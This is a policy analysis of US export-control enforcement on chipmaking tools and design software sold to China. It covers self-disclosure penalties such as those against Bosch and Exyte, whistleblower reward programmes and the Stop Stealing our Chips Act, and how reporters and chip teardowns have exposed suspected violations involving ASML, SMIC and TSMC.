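In January 2026 BIS announced a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) stressed that BIS imposed the fine even though independent distributors had made the deliveries and Exyte had cooperated. The penalty was also slightly more than half the value of the goods, and half is the ceiling for the base penalty in a disclosed case that is not egregious. BIS must have treated the case as egregious or raised the penalty for another reason, but it does not explain which. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026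 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* takes a more favourable view, noting that the legal maximum was over $5 million.

In the settlement, Exyte got a lower fine, and BIS agreed not to bring further proceedings over the transactions in the charges or any others that Exyte had described in detail in its disclosure. A company that reports thoroughly can therefore settle violations that BIS never charges.

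Another supplier made a similar mistake with the same customer but did not come forward on its own. Coastal, a Californian firm, sold brushes that chipmakers can use in production to SMIC's Beijing company and another SMIC affiliate. After BIS made an inquiry, a senior executive told the agency that Coastal had not known such sales needed a licence, according to Kharon, a research company. Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures, so it had little chance of finding the problem itself.

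GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips rather than chipmaking equipment, reported its own violations. Between February 2021 and October 2022, it sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It paid a $500,000 penalty, which reflected what BIS called a "significant reduction" for its disclosure and cooperation.

Bosch, also included for comparison, failed to recognise its violations for years. Two of the engineering group's German subsidiaries sold sensors and automotive software to Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024. The goods were made outside the United States, but a foreign direct product rule covered them because of the equipment used to make or test them.

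On 25 August 2020, a compliance employee in Germany told managers at the sensor subsidiary that the Huawei rule did not affect their products with less than 25 percent American content. The employee had confused that rule, which depends on how a product is made, with the separate limit on American content. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the subsidiary relied on this advice for more than four years.

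Bosch had many chances to discover the mistake. In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested its chips warned that products it had worked on might be barred from going to Huawei. That same month, Bosch's American compliance staff asked for details of the production equipment, but a senior manager at the subsidiary replied that he hoped the request was unnecessary because his team was busy with the chip shortage. BIS believes proper answers would probably have exposed the problem.

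A foreign toolmaker nearly exposed it too. In February 2021 the supplier of Bosch's epitaxy machines, which deposit thin layers of silicon on wafers, asked a Bosch factory to certify that it would not use the machines to make parts for companies such as Huawei. A compliance employee advised the factory correctly, but the factory signed after the senior manager sent it the old email. Two years later, a prospective chip supplier refused to make products for Huawei without a licence and pointed to a $300 million penalty BIS had imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate. Bosch's compliance staff dismissed this as the supplier's internal policy.

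Bosch eventually identified the violations itself, stopped the sales and hired outside lawyers. It told BIS and the Justice Department during its internal investigation. BIS does not explain in its order what prompted Bosch to look again. The last charged sale was on 26 September 2024, ten days after BIS published its new penalty rules, but nothing in the order connects the two.

In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch $36,184,680, half the value of the $72.4 million in sales and the maximum for a disclosed case that is not egregious. Prosecutors declined to bring charges in the Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a letter to the company's lawyers. They cited the disclosure, Bosch's cooperation and its reforms, which included 66 additional compliance employees. They also required Bosch to surrender its $11.4 million profit, but each agency credited the other's demand against its own,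 so the total remained $36.2 million.

The table compares these cases with that of Integra Technologies, which disclosed sales of transistors and related products to Russian users.

| Company | Value of violations | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1m | $0.5m | 3% |
| Integra (2024) | $6.67m | $3.3m | 49% |
| Exyte (2026) | $2.85m | $1.5m | 53% |
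| Bosch (2026) | $72.4m | $36.2m | 50% |

None of the four sells chipmaking machines or design software. GlobalFoundries received far milder treatment than the others, and a company deciding whether to disclose would have trouble predicting which kind it would get.

### How many disclosures end in a fine?

Most companies that disclose violations pay no penalty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS has described nearly all past disclosures as ending in a warning letter or no action, and places Exyte, GlobalFoundries and Integra in a small group that paid penalties. BIS's description gives no exact figure and covers trivial filing errors as well as serious violations, so it is a poor guide to the odds for a toolmaker that has shipped a machine to a factory on the Entity List. The fined companies had dealt with buyers on the Entity List or in Russia, and a toolmaker with an unlicensed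 sale to SMIC would resemble them more than it would a firm that made a filing error.

BIS publishes an order when it settles a case for money, but not when it closes one with a letter. A toolmaker could have reported an illegal shipment years ago and received a warning without the public hearing of it. The lack of a well-known disclosure by a toolmaker or EDA vendor is therefore weak evidence that none has made one.

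### Which violations do companies fail to report?

Companies can report only what they recognise as a violation. Exyte's deliveries could be reported only once someone at the parent company understood that the rules covered them. Applied Materials believed its Korean machines were lawful, and Bosch believed the same of its sensors for four years. A larger penalty discount would not have led either company to report something it thought was legal.

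Staff may also hide sales from the people who would decide whether to disclose them, as Cadence's employees in China did. Salespeople who earn commissions on the deals gain little from a smaller fine for the company.

Officials and some lawyers argue that better incentives can reach these cases indirectly. The more a company can save by disclosing, the more reason it has to pay for staff who look for violations. BIS's guidelines also give credit for a compliance programme that uncovers a problem. Paul, Weiss expects the new Justice Department policy and rewards for insiders to make companies race to report violations before their own employees do.

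The Bosch settlement is the government's main example of self-disclosure. In the BIS (2026) announcement, David Peters, the agency's head of export enforcement, called the case both a warning and an example of the benefits of disclosure. Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* reports that John Eisenberg, who leads the National Security Division, described the decision not to prosecute as the first of its kind for his division. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also sees "tangible benefits" for companies that disclose.

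Bosch would have faced a base penalty of up to $72.4 million without disclosure, or about $145 million in an egregious case. But the $36.2 million it did pay was still more than three times its profit on the sales, so disclosing would have made financial sense only for a company that saw a serious risk of being caught.

Companies can also learn what the law requires from penalties against others. The supplier that refused to make Bosch's Huawei products had learned from Seagate's case. Toolmakers that finish American machines abroad should likewise have learned from the Applied Materials settlement that BIS may still consider those machines American. A toolmaker that has already shipped such machines to a listed customer can no longer easily claim to believe that those sales were legal, and now has them to disclose.

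Disclosing is still a difficult decision, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. It warns that if BIS becomes harsher towards companies that disclose, more of them may prefer to deal with violations internally. The firm adds that BIS has become harder to predict because it has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff while the administration wants more enforcement. BIS alone decides how much weight a disclosure carries, and a company learns the decision only after handing over the names and documents that investigators would need.

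The executives who must approve a disclosure may have personal reasons to avoid one. The Justice Department's letter to Bosch protects the company from prosecution but does not protect individuals. So a manager who approved an illegal sale could save the company money by disclosing it, but expose himself to criminal charges.

BIS has few other good ways to learn of violations if companies don't report them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in illicit sales*, a 2024 Senate inquiry found the bureau underfunded and dependent on companies to comply voluntarily, though the outlet thinks this has since changed.

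An employee may understand the problem long before the company's leaders are ready to report it. In May 2023 a contract manager at Bosch's sensor subsidiary found the correct guidance on Huawei and forwarded it to two senior managers. When they did not respond, the employee followed up, and one of the managers asked to meet in person. BIS found no evidence that the subsidiary pursued the matter after that meeting, and the sales continued for another 16 months.

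## Do whistleblowers bring in cases, and can they be paid?

An employee whose managers ignore a warning, as happened to the contract manager at Bosch, can also take it to the US government. Nobody has publicly traced any case against a toolmaker or EDA vendor, including the Cadence and Applied Materials cases, to an insider who did so.

That silence proves little, because the agencies try to keep informants' identities secret. In the guidance for its reward programme, the Department of Justice (2024) promises not to reveal anything likely to identify a whistleblower unless law or policy requires it. Defendants can sometimes learn an informant's name in court, but Cadence pleaded guilty and Applied Materials settled, so neither case reached a trial where an informant might have testified.

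When an agency announces a reward payment, the public learns that an informant contributed to the case. JD Supra's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces First-Ever Whistleblower Reward* (2026) describes one such announcement, for a $1 million payment in January 2026. BIS has no reward programme, so it has no such payments to announce.

The closest public example involves AI servers rather than chipmaking tools. In March 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people over the alleged smuggling of $390 million worth of servers, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The brief treats the arrests as evidence that insiders will come forward, but this evidence is thin because an anonymous tip could also come from a competitor or a customer.

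### What an employee could receive today

The four American programmes that might seem to cover an employee who reports an illegal tool sale do not pay for penalties that BIS imposes under ECRA alone.

| Programme | The award is a share of | Size of the share | What the case must involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department corporate awards | Forfeited assets, after costs | Up to 30% of the first $100m and 5% of the next $400m | Corporate crime in a listed area |
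| FinCEN (Treasury) | Fines and penalties, but not forfeitures | 10–30% | A Treasury or Justice action under one of four statutes |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fines and other payments | 10–30% | A breach of securities law |
| False Claims Act | Money the government recovers | 15–30% | Fraud involving public money |

The Justice Department's Criminal Division opened its whistleblower awards programme in August 2024 and expanded the list of subjects it covers in May 2025. The current list, on the department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, includes "sanctions offenses" and "trade, tariff, and customs fraud" but not export controls. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular countries, companies or people, and the Treasury administers most of them. The licence requirement for a chipmaking tool comes from a different statute and department.

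An informant could still argue that a toolmaker committed trade fraud by putting a false buyer's name on an export filing. But the department has sole discretion over awards, and under the 2024 guidance no court can review its decision. Anyone reporting only an ECRA violation would be relying on prosecutors to interpret their list of covered offenses broadly.

The informant would also need prosecutors to obtain forfeiture of more than $1 million in assets. Fines don't count, so an informant would have received nothing from the BIS settlement with Applied Materials, which was a civil penalty. A forfeiture of $45.3 million, the value of Cadence's sales to the university's alias, would allow an award of up to $13.6 million before costs are deducted, if the subject qualified.

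The 2024 guidance also bars awards to people who directed, planned or knowingly profited from the crime, but not to someone who played a minimal part. It would probably have excluded the salespeople who arranged Cadence's deals, though a technician who only installed the hardware might have qualified.

The department also used to turn away anyone who could have claimed a reward from another program. It dropped that rule on 30 July 2026 and now disqualifies only people who have received another award for reporting much the same misconduct, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on “Other Program” Claimants* (2026). An employee unsure which agency will act can therefore report to several. The revision did not change the list of subjects the program covers.

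### Does the Treasury's programme cover export violations?

The law firm Paul, Weiss states that the whistleblower programme at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) does not extend to ECRA violations, while analysts at IAPS think it may reach some of them as "related activities". FinCEN's proposed rule, published on 1 April 2026, shows that each is right about a different kind of case.

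Under FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a whistleblower can receive an award only for a "covered action", which is a case that the Treasury or the Justice Department brings under one of four statutes and that produces more than $1 million in fines and similar payments. The statutes are the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to guard against money laundering; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many sanctions; the Trading With the Enemy Act; and a law against foreign drug traffickers. A BIS penalty under ECRA does not qualify, because BIS is part of the Commerce Department and ECRA is not one of the four statutes.

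Once a covered action exists, however, the informant can also claim a share of a "related action" based on the same information. Any federal agency with the legal authority, including BIS, can bring one. FinCEN states in the proposal that there can be no related action without a covered one.

Suppose an employee reports that a toolmaker sold machines to a factory whose owner is also under Treasury sanctions. The Treasury collects $20 million for the sanctions violation, and BIS collects $100 million for the unlicensed export. The employee could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the combined $120 million, or $12 million to $36 million. If the owner were not under sanctions and BIS alone collected $100 million, the employee would receive nothing. The Applied Materials settlement was like this second case, with no sanctions violation and a penalty collected only by BIS.

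An informant's award may depend largely on which charges prosecutors choose. FinCEN would count all the fines in a Justice Department case even if only one charge fell under a covered statute, so adding an IEEPA charge to an ECRA prosecution could make the whole fine count toward an award. Before ECRA became law in 2018, the government brought some export cases under IEEPA. An informant with evidence of sales from that period might still qualify, but fewer such cases remain as time passes.

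Even an informant who qualified for an award would have had to wait for payment. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) notes that FinCEN proposed the rule more than five years after Congress created the programme. According to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program* page in May 2026, the agency would start processing and paying awards only after it had a final rule.

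FinCEN already takes tips, though, and shares them with the Justice Department section that prosecutes export crimes. The proposed rule would also let FinCEN share tips with BIS, according to Mayer Brown (2026). An employee whose tip to FinCEN started a successful export case could still have no claim to a share of the penalty.

The programme is otherwise fairly open. Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) notes that compliance officers and people outside the United States can claim, and that informants need not report internally first. Compliance officers must generally wait 120 days after obtaining the information. FinCEN would exclude certain foreign officials, which could rule out staff at a customer such as the military university that bought from Cadence.

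### Securities law and the False Claims Act

The SEC rewards people who report breaches of securities law, and shipping a machine without a licence is not one. But a listed toolmaker could also violate securities law if it misled investors about the legality of its Chinese sales. An insider who reported this could claim a share of what the SEC collected for it, but not a share of the BIS penalty, which is not a securities penalty. The SEC did subpoena Applied Materials over its shipments to China, so one investigation can involve both export and securities law.

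Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The National Law Review's *DOJ Adds Procurement Fraud, Tariff, Sanctions and Immigration Violations* gives procurement fraud and customs fraud as examples of what the statute covers. Both cheat the government out of money. A toolmaker that sells to SMIC without a licence takes no money from the government, so the sale alone gives an employee no basis to sue under the Act. An employee might have a case if the company had won a federal grant or contract by falsely certifying that it obeyed export law.

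### What the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would change

Congress is considering a reward programme specifically for export violations. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would add the programme to ECRA, so a BIS penalty would count towards a reward even without a case from another department. Despite the title, the bill covers every kind of item under ECRA, including chipmaking machines and design software.

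An informant could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. The information would have to come from the informant's own knowledge or analysis, and it would not qualify if the Commerce Department already had it from another source. Foreigners could claim a reward, but people on the Entity List could not. Informants could report anonymously, though Commerce could require a name before paying.

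The bill would give Commerce 120 days to set up the programme and a secure website for reports. Commerce would have to judge within 60 days whether each report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the informant at least every 90 days, leaving out anything that might harm the investigation. FinCEN's proposal has no comparable duty to update informants.

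Employers could not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass someone for reporting a violation to the government or inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. These protections would not apply to anyone who knowingly made a false report.

If the Act had been in force and an insider's information had led to Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty, the award would have been about $25 million to $76 million. Two employees who reported jointly would have split it equally.

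Because the award would be a percentage of the fine, an employee could earn more by letting violations continue before reporting them. The average shipment in the Applied case was worth about $2.25 million, so the maximum fine for one shipment would have been about $4.5 million and the award $450,000 to $1.35 million. An employee who reported the first shipment and stopped the rest would have earned far less than one who waited until all of them had gone out, despite doing far more for the export controls. Commerce would have to consider timeliness when setting the percentage, but raising it from 10 to 30 percent would only triple the award, while the maximum fine for all the shipments was more than fifty times the maximum for one.

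The award would not be certain either. Under the Senate text Commerce "may" pay, whereas the law behind FinCEN's programme guarantees eligible informants at least 10 percent. Commerce is also supposed to reward information that leads to forfeiture, but the Senate's clause on awards provides only for a share of fines. If agents seized a smuggled machine and nobody paid a fine, the informant would have no defined award.

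The House version, as Paul, Weiss describes it, applies only to fines above $1 million, while the Senate text has no minimum. For a $500,000 penalty like the one GlobalFoundries paid, an informant could receive $50,000 to $150,000 under the Senate text and nothing under the House version.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' vote-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version on 20 May, by unanimous consent according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), published by a law firm that represents informants and supports the bill. If the two chambers do not pass the same text before this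 Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Do rewards lead to more detection?

The bill's sponsors modelled it on the SEC programme, NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* reports. Since 2011 that programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions and paid more than $2.2 billion in awards, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed*. The SEC pays only when information has helped a case succeed, so the awards are good evidence that informants were useful. They don't show how many of those cases the SEC would have found anyway, or how many informants would have come forward without the money.

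Research on what the programme has achieved is limited. IAPS says it shows less fraud in financial reports, less insider trading and stronger compliance programmes, but calls the effect on violations "understudied" and its own conclusion tentative. These findings are mostly about deterrence. A company that fears its employees may report it has reason to behave better, and fewer violations could mean fewer cases. That would be a success for export controls, but counting penalties would not reveal it.

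Rewards seem to attract informants quickly. JD Supra cites a Justice Department official who spoke of a "frenzy" of people seeking rewards from the antitrust programme, which made its first payment six months after its launch. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, so distance from Washington does not stop everyone from reporting.

It is uncertain whether this would carry over to toolmakers. At Cadence, where several employees knew that the customer was a problem, a reward could plausibly have persuaded one of them to report it. At Applied Materials, a reward might have led someone to question the company's view that the Korean route was lawful, but they would not have learned from it that BIS disagreed.

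Awards also depend on the violator paying the fine. A small dealer in China that resells used machines may have no American assets and no intention of paying a US penalty. IAPS concedes that informants have little reason to report such firms, but argues that many violators are large enough, or do enough business in the United States, for BIS to reach. Toolmakers and the main EDA vendors fit that description much better than dealers in second-hand parts.

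### False reports, bypassed compliance offices and too few investigators

The Senate bill includes safeguards against false accusations, which large rewards could encourage. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury before they could be paid, and Commerce could ban people who repeatedly sent in reports that were not credible. Informants would also receive no money until BIS had investigated, found a violation and collected a fine.

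Mistaken reports could take up more of BIS's time than dishonest ones. An employee might report a lawful sale to an unlisted SMIC affiliate, or a sale they didn't know was licensed. BIS could reject many of these reports by checking its own lists and licence files, but it would still have to assess every one within 60 days, whatever its workload.

The risk that employees will bypass compliance offices is harder to dismiss. IAPS points out that three-quarters of the people who went to the SEC in fiscal year 2021 had first raised the problem internally. But the SEC encourages internal reporting, and an informant can still be eligible for an award if the company responds by reporting itself. FinCEN's proposal would offer similar protection by treating the date of the internal report as the date the government received the information.

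The Senate bill contains no equivalent. If an employee warns the compliance office and the company then discloses the violation to BIS, Commerce has the information from another source, so on a strict reading the employee could no longer claim an award. Going straight to BIS avoids that risk. The company may also then lose its disclosure discount, which would increase both the fine and the employee's share of it. Commerce could perhaps reduce the problem in its programme rules, but Congress could fix it more reliably by copying the SEC's approach.

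The bill also tries to protect compliance work by disqualifying certain people who learn of violations through compliance or audit roles from claiming awards. They could still claim if 120 days had passed since they reported the problem internally, the same period that the Justice Department gives companies to disclose. They could also claim if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that a report was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The financial-harm exception suits securities fraud better than exports to a military university. The Justice Department's 2024 guidance has an exception for crimes likely to harm national security, which would make more sense for export cases.

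BIS has a small staff and may not be able to investigate more tips. IAPS responds that insiders can supply documents and context that make cases easier to prove, and that the new programme could help pay for investigations. It expects a dedicated fund to build up within a year or two because BIS collects penalties regularly, with a median of $29 million a year since fiscal year 2011.

That timetable looks too optimistic under the Senate text. Only fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information would go into the fund, and any money not needed for the year's expenses or outstanding awards would go back to the Treasury. Until the first fines arrived, which could take years, BIS would have to run the programme from its existing budget.

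### Informants in China

At Cadence, the employees who knew most about the customer worked in China, and reporting what they knew to American investigators could have put them in serious danger. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits people in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. In 2023 China also widened its definition of espionage to include documents and data related to national security. Chinese police might therefore treat a salesman as a spy if he sent BIS a military university's contracts.

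The Senate bill would do little to protect him. Commerce would have to keep his identity confidential, but it could share information about him with foreign law enforcement agencies and might have to reveal his name to a defendant in a public proceeding. An American court could award him double back pay from his employer but could not stop a criminal prosecution in China. A multimillion-dollar payment from the US government would also be hard to hide.

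A reward may therefore appeal more to people who have left China or can see the evidence from outside it. Cadence's lawyers eventually spotted the alias in company records. An employee outside China with access to those records could have taken them to BIS years earlier, but no American programme would have promised a reward for an ECRA case.

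## What have reporters, chip analysts and legislators uncovered?

Reporters, chip analysts and legislators can publish evidence about an illegal sale without the risks an employee in China would face. Their work may give the authorities a first lead or only publicise an investigation already under way. For toolmakers and design-software vendors, all the clear examples are leaks about existing investigations or official suspicions. No known penalty against these companies began with a lead from such work.

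### What became of the Synopsys investigation?

In April 2022 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Synopsys. Its unnamed sources described allegations that Synopsys had worked with affiliates in China to supply chip designs and software to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, for chips that SMIC would manufacture. Synopsys had already disclosed in December 2021 that BIS had subpoenaed it over "transactions with certain Chinese entities", according to the Taipei Times (2022), which carried the Bloomberg story. Bloomberg added the names of the customers and the nature of the allegations.

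Synopsys did not disclose when it received the subpoena. BIS sent one to Cadence in February 2021, so the agency may have been asking both vendors about their Chinese customers that year. There is no public evidence that one inquiry led to the other.

Electronics360's *Synopsys under investigation for allegedly supplying software to Chinese vendors* (2022) reported that Synopsys denied any wrongdoing. BIS told Bloomberg that it makes any enforcement action public once an investigation has concluded, and no penalty against Synopsys over these allegations is known. BIS could have closed the case with an unpublished letter, or it could still be investigating, in which case the investigation has already lasted longer than Cadence's did.

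Reuters' 2023 report on Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea also came after the first subpoena. In both cases reporters learned about an investigation from people who knew of it, so the government must have had its lead before they did.

### Is there an ASML extreme ultraviolet machine in China?

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. To make the most advanced chips, chipmakers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell any to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine.

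According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. They finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. The engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Gadgetbyte Nepal's *China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own EUV Chip Machines*, citing Reuters, adds that the parts came from the secondary market, which suggests that dealers or previous owners sold them. Reuters' later article *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* describes the prototype as still years from production.

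Of all the press reports about toolmakers' products, this one was the most likely to have given the authorities new information, because it described a secret project and its sources had close knowledge of it. It is not publicly known whether American or Dutch officials already knew about the parts.

The story does not identify an illegal sale, however. A Chinese factory might have lawfully bought an older ASML machine years earlier and then sold it for parts. A dealer elsewhere might have exported a component that needed no licence, or one that did. To build a case, investigators would need to identify individual parts, trace them to their original machines and establish who had owned each machine. Any violator might be a dealer ASML had never heard of. No penalty against ASML or a parts dealer is known to have followed the report.

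Six months later, Bloomberg reported that the US government suspected something more serious. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that the government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. The government already had this suspicion before it leaked to the press. Particle.news' *U.S. Officials Tell ASML They Fear an EUV Lithography Machine Is in* dates the meetings to April 2026, two months before the story.

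ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China. Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company also denied shipping any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The Dutch foreign ministry responded that it enforces its licensing rules very strictly.

A whole machine would be hard to lose track of, since the most advanced models weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. ASML claims to know the location of every one it has built, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. According to Particle.news's summary of an internal ASML briefing, 314 machines are in use and 26 have been decommissioned, with none in China. ASML also monitors the machines remotely.

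The officials told Bloomberg that they had evidence but did not show it to the reporters, according to PC Gamer's *The US is worried China could have a top-spec chipmaking machine*. The evidence they described was narrower than the headline accusation. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, reports that it concerned shipments of EUV-related components and transport equipment.

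Those shipments, if they happened, would not prove that a working machine had reached China. ASML and the officials could both be telling the truth. Equipment for moving a heavy machine might look EUV-related to an official without being specially designed for use in an EUV machine. ASML's denial also covers only what ASML shipped, and someone else could have sold parts from a decommissioned machine. Officials may also have heard about the Chinese prototype and its ASML parts and mistaken it for an ASML machine, though that is speculation.

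On the public evidence, ASML's account of the whole machines is more convincing than the accusation, because the company gave a count that a government could check and the officials produced no evidence. The question of parts is more open. No public official finding confirms either suspicion, and ASML is not known to have been penalized over either.

### How a chip reveals the factory that made it

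While reporters depend on what people tell them, chip analysts can examine a chip for physical evidence of how it was made. TechInsights, a Canadian research company, buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells its findings to subscribers.

Analysts first remove the processor and open its packaging to expose the die, the small piece of silicon that carries the circuits. They read any markings, measure the die and photograph its layout. Markings or structures characteristic of a known manufacturer may suggest where the die came from.

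They then use powerful microscopes to measure the circuits. The important measurements are "pitches", the distances at which a feature repeats. Analysts measure the pitch of the transistors' gates, which switch the current on and off, and of their fins, the thin ridges of silicon that the current flows through. They also measure the lowest layers of metal wiring. Each manufacturing process has its own combination of dimensions and structures, so analysts can compare an unfamiliar chip with chips whose maker they know.

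In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an unexpectedly advanced processor called the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights took one apart for Bloomberg and found that the processor's die measured 107 square millimetres, only 2 percent more than that of the older Kirin 9000. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the older chip, so an outsider might reasonably have wondered whether Huawei was using up old stock.

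The closer examination ruled this out. TechInsights concluded from distinctive features of the die that SMIC had made the chip. Its smallest structures were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those of a 5-nanometre one, and the pitches of its gates, fins and wiring matched a 7-nanometre process. These names are industry labels for generations of technology and no longer correspond to a single measurement. The older chip had used TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The older chip's markings and layout were also different, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*.

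The result embarrassed the US government, which had hoped to stop China's progress well short of this point. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, report that Washington opened an investigation into the processor after the phone came out. A product on public sale can therefore prompt an official inquiry, though no penalty against a toolmaker is known to have resulted from this one. Applied Materials' penalty did not result from it, since the company had disclosed its first known subpoena ten months before Huawei released the phone.

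### Why the chip does not identify an illegal tool sale

The Huawei processor was strong evidence that SMIC had used foreign tools, because in 2023 China had no commercially viable lithography machine of its own that could do this work. It still had none in October 2025, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Reuters reported in 2026 that China had since begun producing the relevant kind of machine. As those machines improve, an advanced Chinese chip will become weaker evidence that its maker used foreign machines.

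In October 2023, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that SMIC had used ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, a less advanced type than EUV. Air Freight News, which carried the story as *Controversial chip in Huawei phone produced on ASML machine*, noted that there was no suggestion the sales had broken export rules. At the time, ASML could still legally ship even its more advanced immersion models to China, because the new Dutch restrictions did not take effect until January 2024.

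In March 2024 Koc and Hawkins added that SMIC had also used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Some of their sources said that SMIC had obtained this equipment before October 2022, when the United States banned such sales to China.

That date does not settle whether the sales were legal. SMIC was added to the Entity List in December 2020, so an American machine delivered to it in 2021 needed a licence even though the wider ban had not yet begun. The implanters in the Applied Materials case arrived between the listing and the ban. Bloomberg's story did not identify the machine models SMIC had used for the phone chip, and no public evidence links the chip to those implanters.

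Many deliveries to SMIC were lawful because BIS had approved them. The House committee obtained figures on two unnamed toolmakers' licence applications for exports to SMIC and its affiliates.

| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 (56%) | 39 (59%) |
| Denied | 22 (11%) | 5 (8%) |
| Returned without a decision | 32 (16%) | 13 (20%) |
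| Still pending | 32 (16%) | 9 (14%) |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

An essay in China Leadership Monitor calls SMIC's ability to make the phone chip "a direct result of loose licensing". The committee thought the approved equipment was very likely not advanced. Both views could be right, because many tools work for several generations of chips. ASML's NXT:1980i, for example, is useful in a factory making 28-nanometre chips but can also help produce 7-nanometre ones. BIS could approve a tool for older chips and later find chips made with it in an advanced phone.

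In that situation the violation might lie in how the factory used the machine, and the toolmaker might have done nothing wrong. The IAPS brief says Chinese chipmakers have probably used imported equipment for advanced production despite a prohibition. A finished chip is good evidence of such use, but it doesn't show which individual machines, out of the many involved, made it, when each one arrived or whether its seller had a licence. It can also be unclear which factory made the chip. In October 2023 a new American rule restricted ASML's sales to one SMIC plant, and Bloomberg could not establish whether that plant had made the Huawei chip.

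An investigator who started from the chip would therefore have to find out which plant made it, list the machines inside, and match each one to a delivery record and a licence. Toolmakers hold much of this information because they install and service their machines. But after October 2022, American suppliers began withdrawing the staff in China who might have recognised a machine in the wrong place.

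### When the chip itself is what someone sold illegally

Chip analysis is much more useful when the rules cover the chip itself. The best-known example, included for comparison, is a die made by TSMC that TechInsights found in 2024 when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, so the die should not have been there.

TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing anything, and TSMC then notified the Commerce Department, according to a source in *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024). The notification came about two weeks before news of the teardown broke on 22 October. Reports of an American investigation into TSMC's work had already appeared by 18 October, when *TSMC says it will take 'prompt action to ensure compliance'* (Lim, 2024) covered the company's response.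 The investigation therefore became public several days before the evidence that had apparently started it.

Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a slightly different history, in which TSMC alerted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Huawei processor. Both accounts could be true, since a company that had just heard from TechInsights would examine a similar order more closely. If the order came first, though, the lead came from TSMC's own checks. Freifeld's source said that the warning from TechInsights had prompted TSMC to act, and IAPS also credits the teardown, so outsiders probably revealed a violation that the authorities had missed.

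The investigation led to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reports that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. IAPS estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through front companies, enough for over a million of its newer Ascend 910C processors. Neither TSMC nor BIS appears to have noticed until someone opened one of the finished products.

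In April 2025, Reuters' sources expected TSMC to face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that the government had not yet taken official action, and no settlement is known to have followed.

The TSMC case also shows why it is hard to count violations by how they came to light. A company that learns of its own violation from an outside laboratory can still be the first to tell the government. If it files the right papers in time, BIS can treat the report as a voluntary self-disclosure, and the eventual order may never mention the laboratory. A customer, rival or analyst may have alerted companies to some violations they seem to have found themselves, perhaps including Exyte's.

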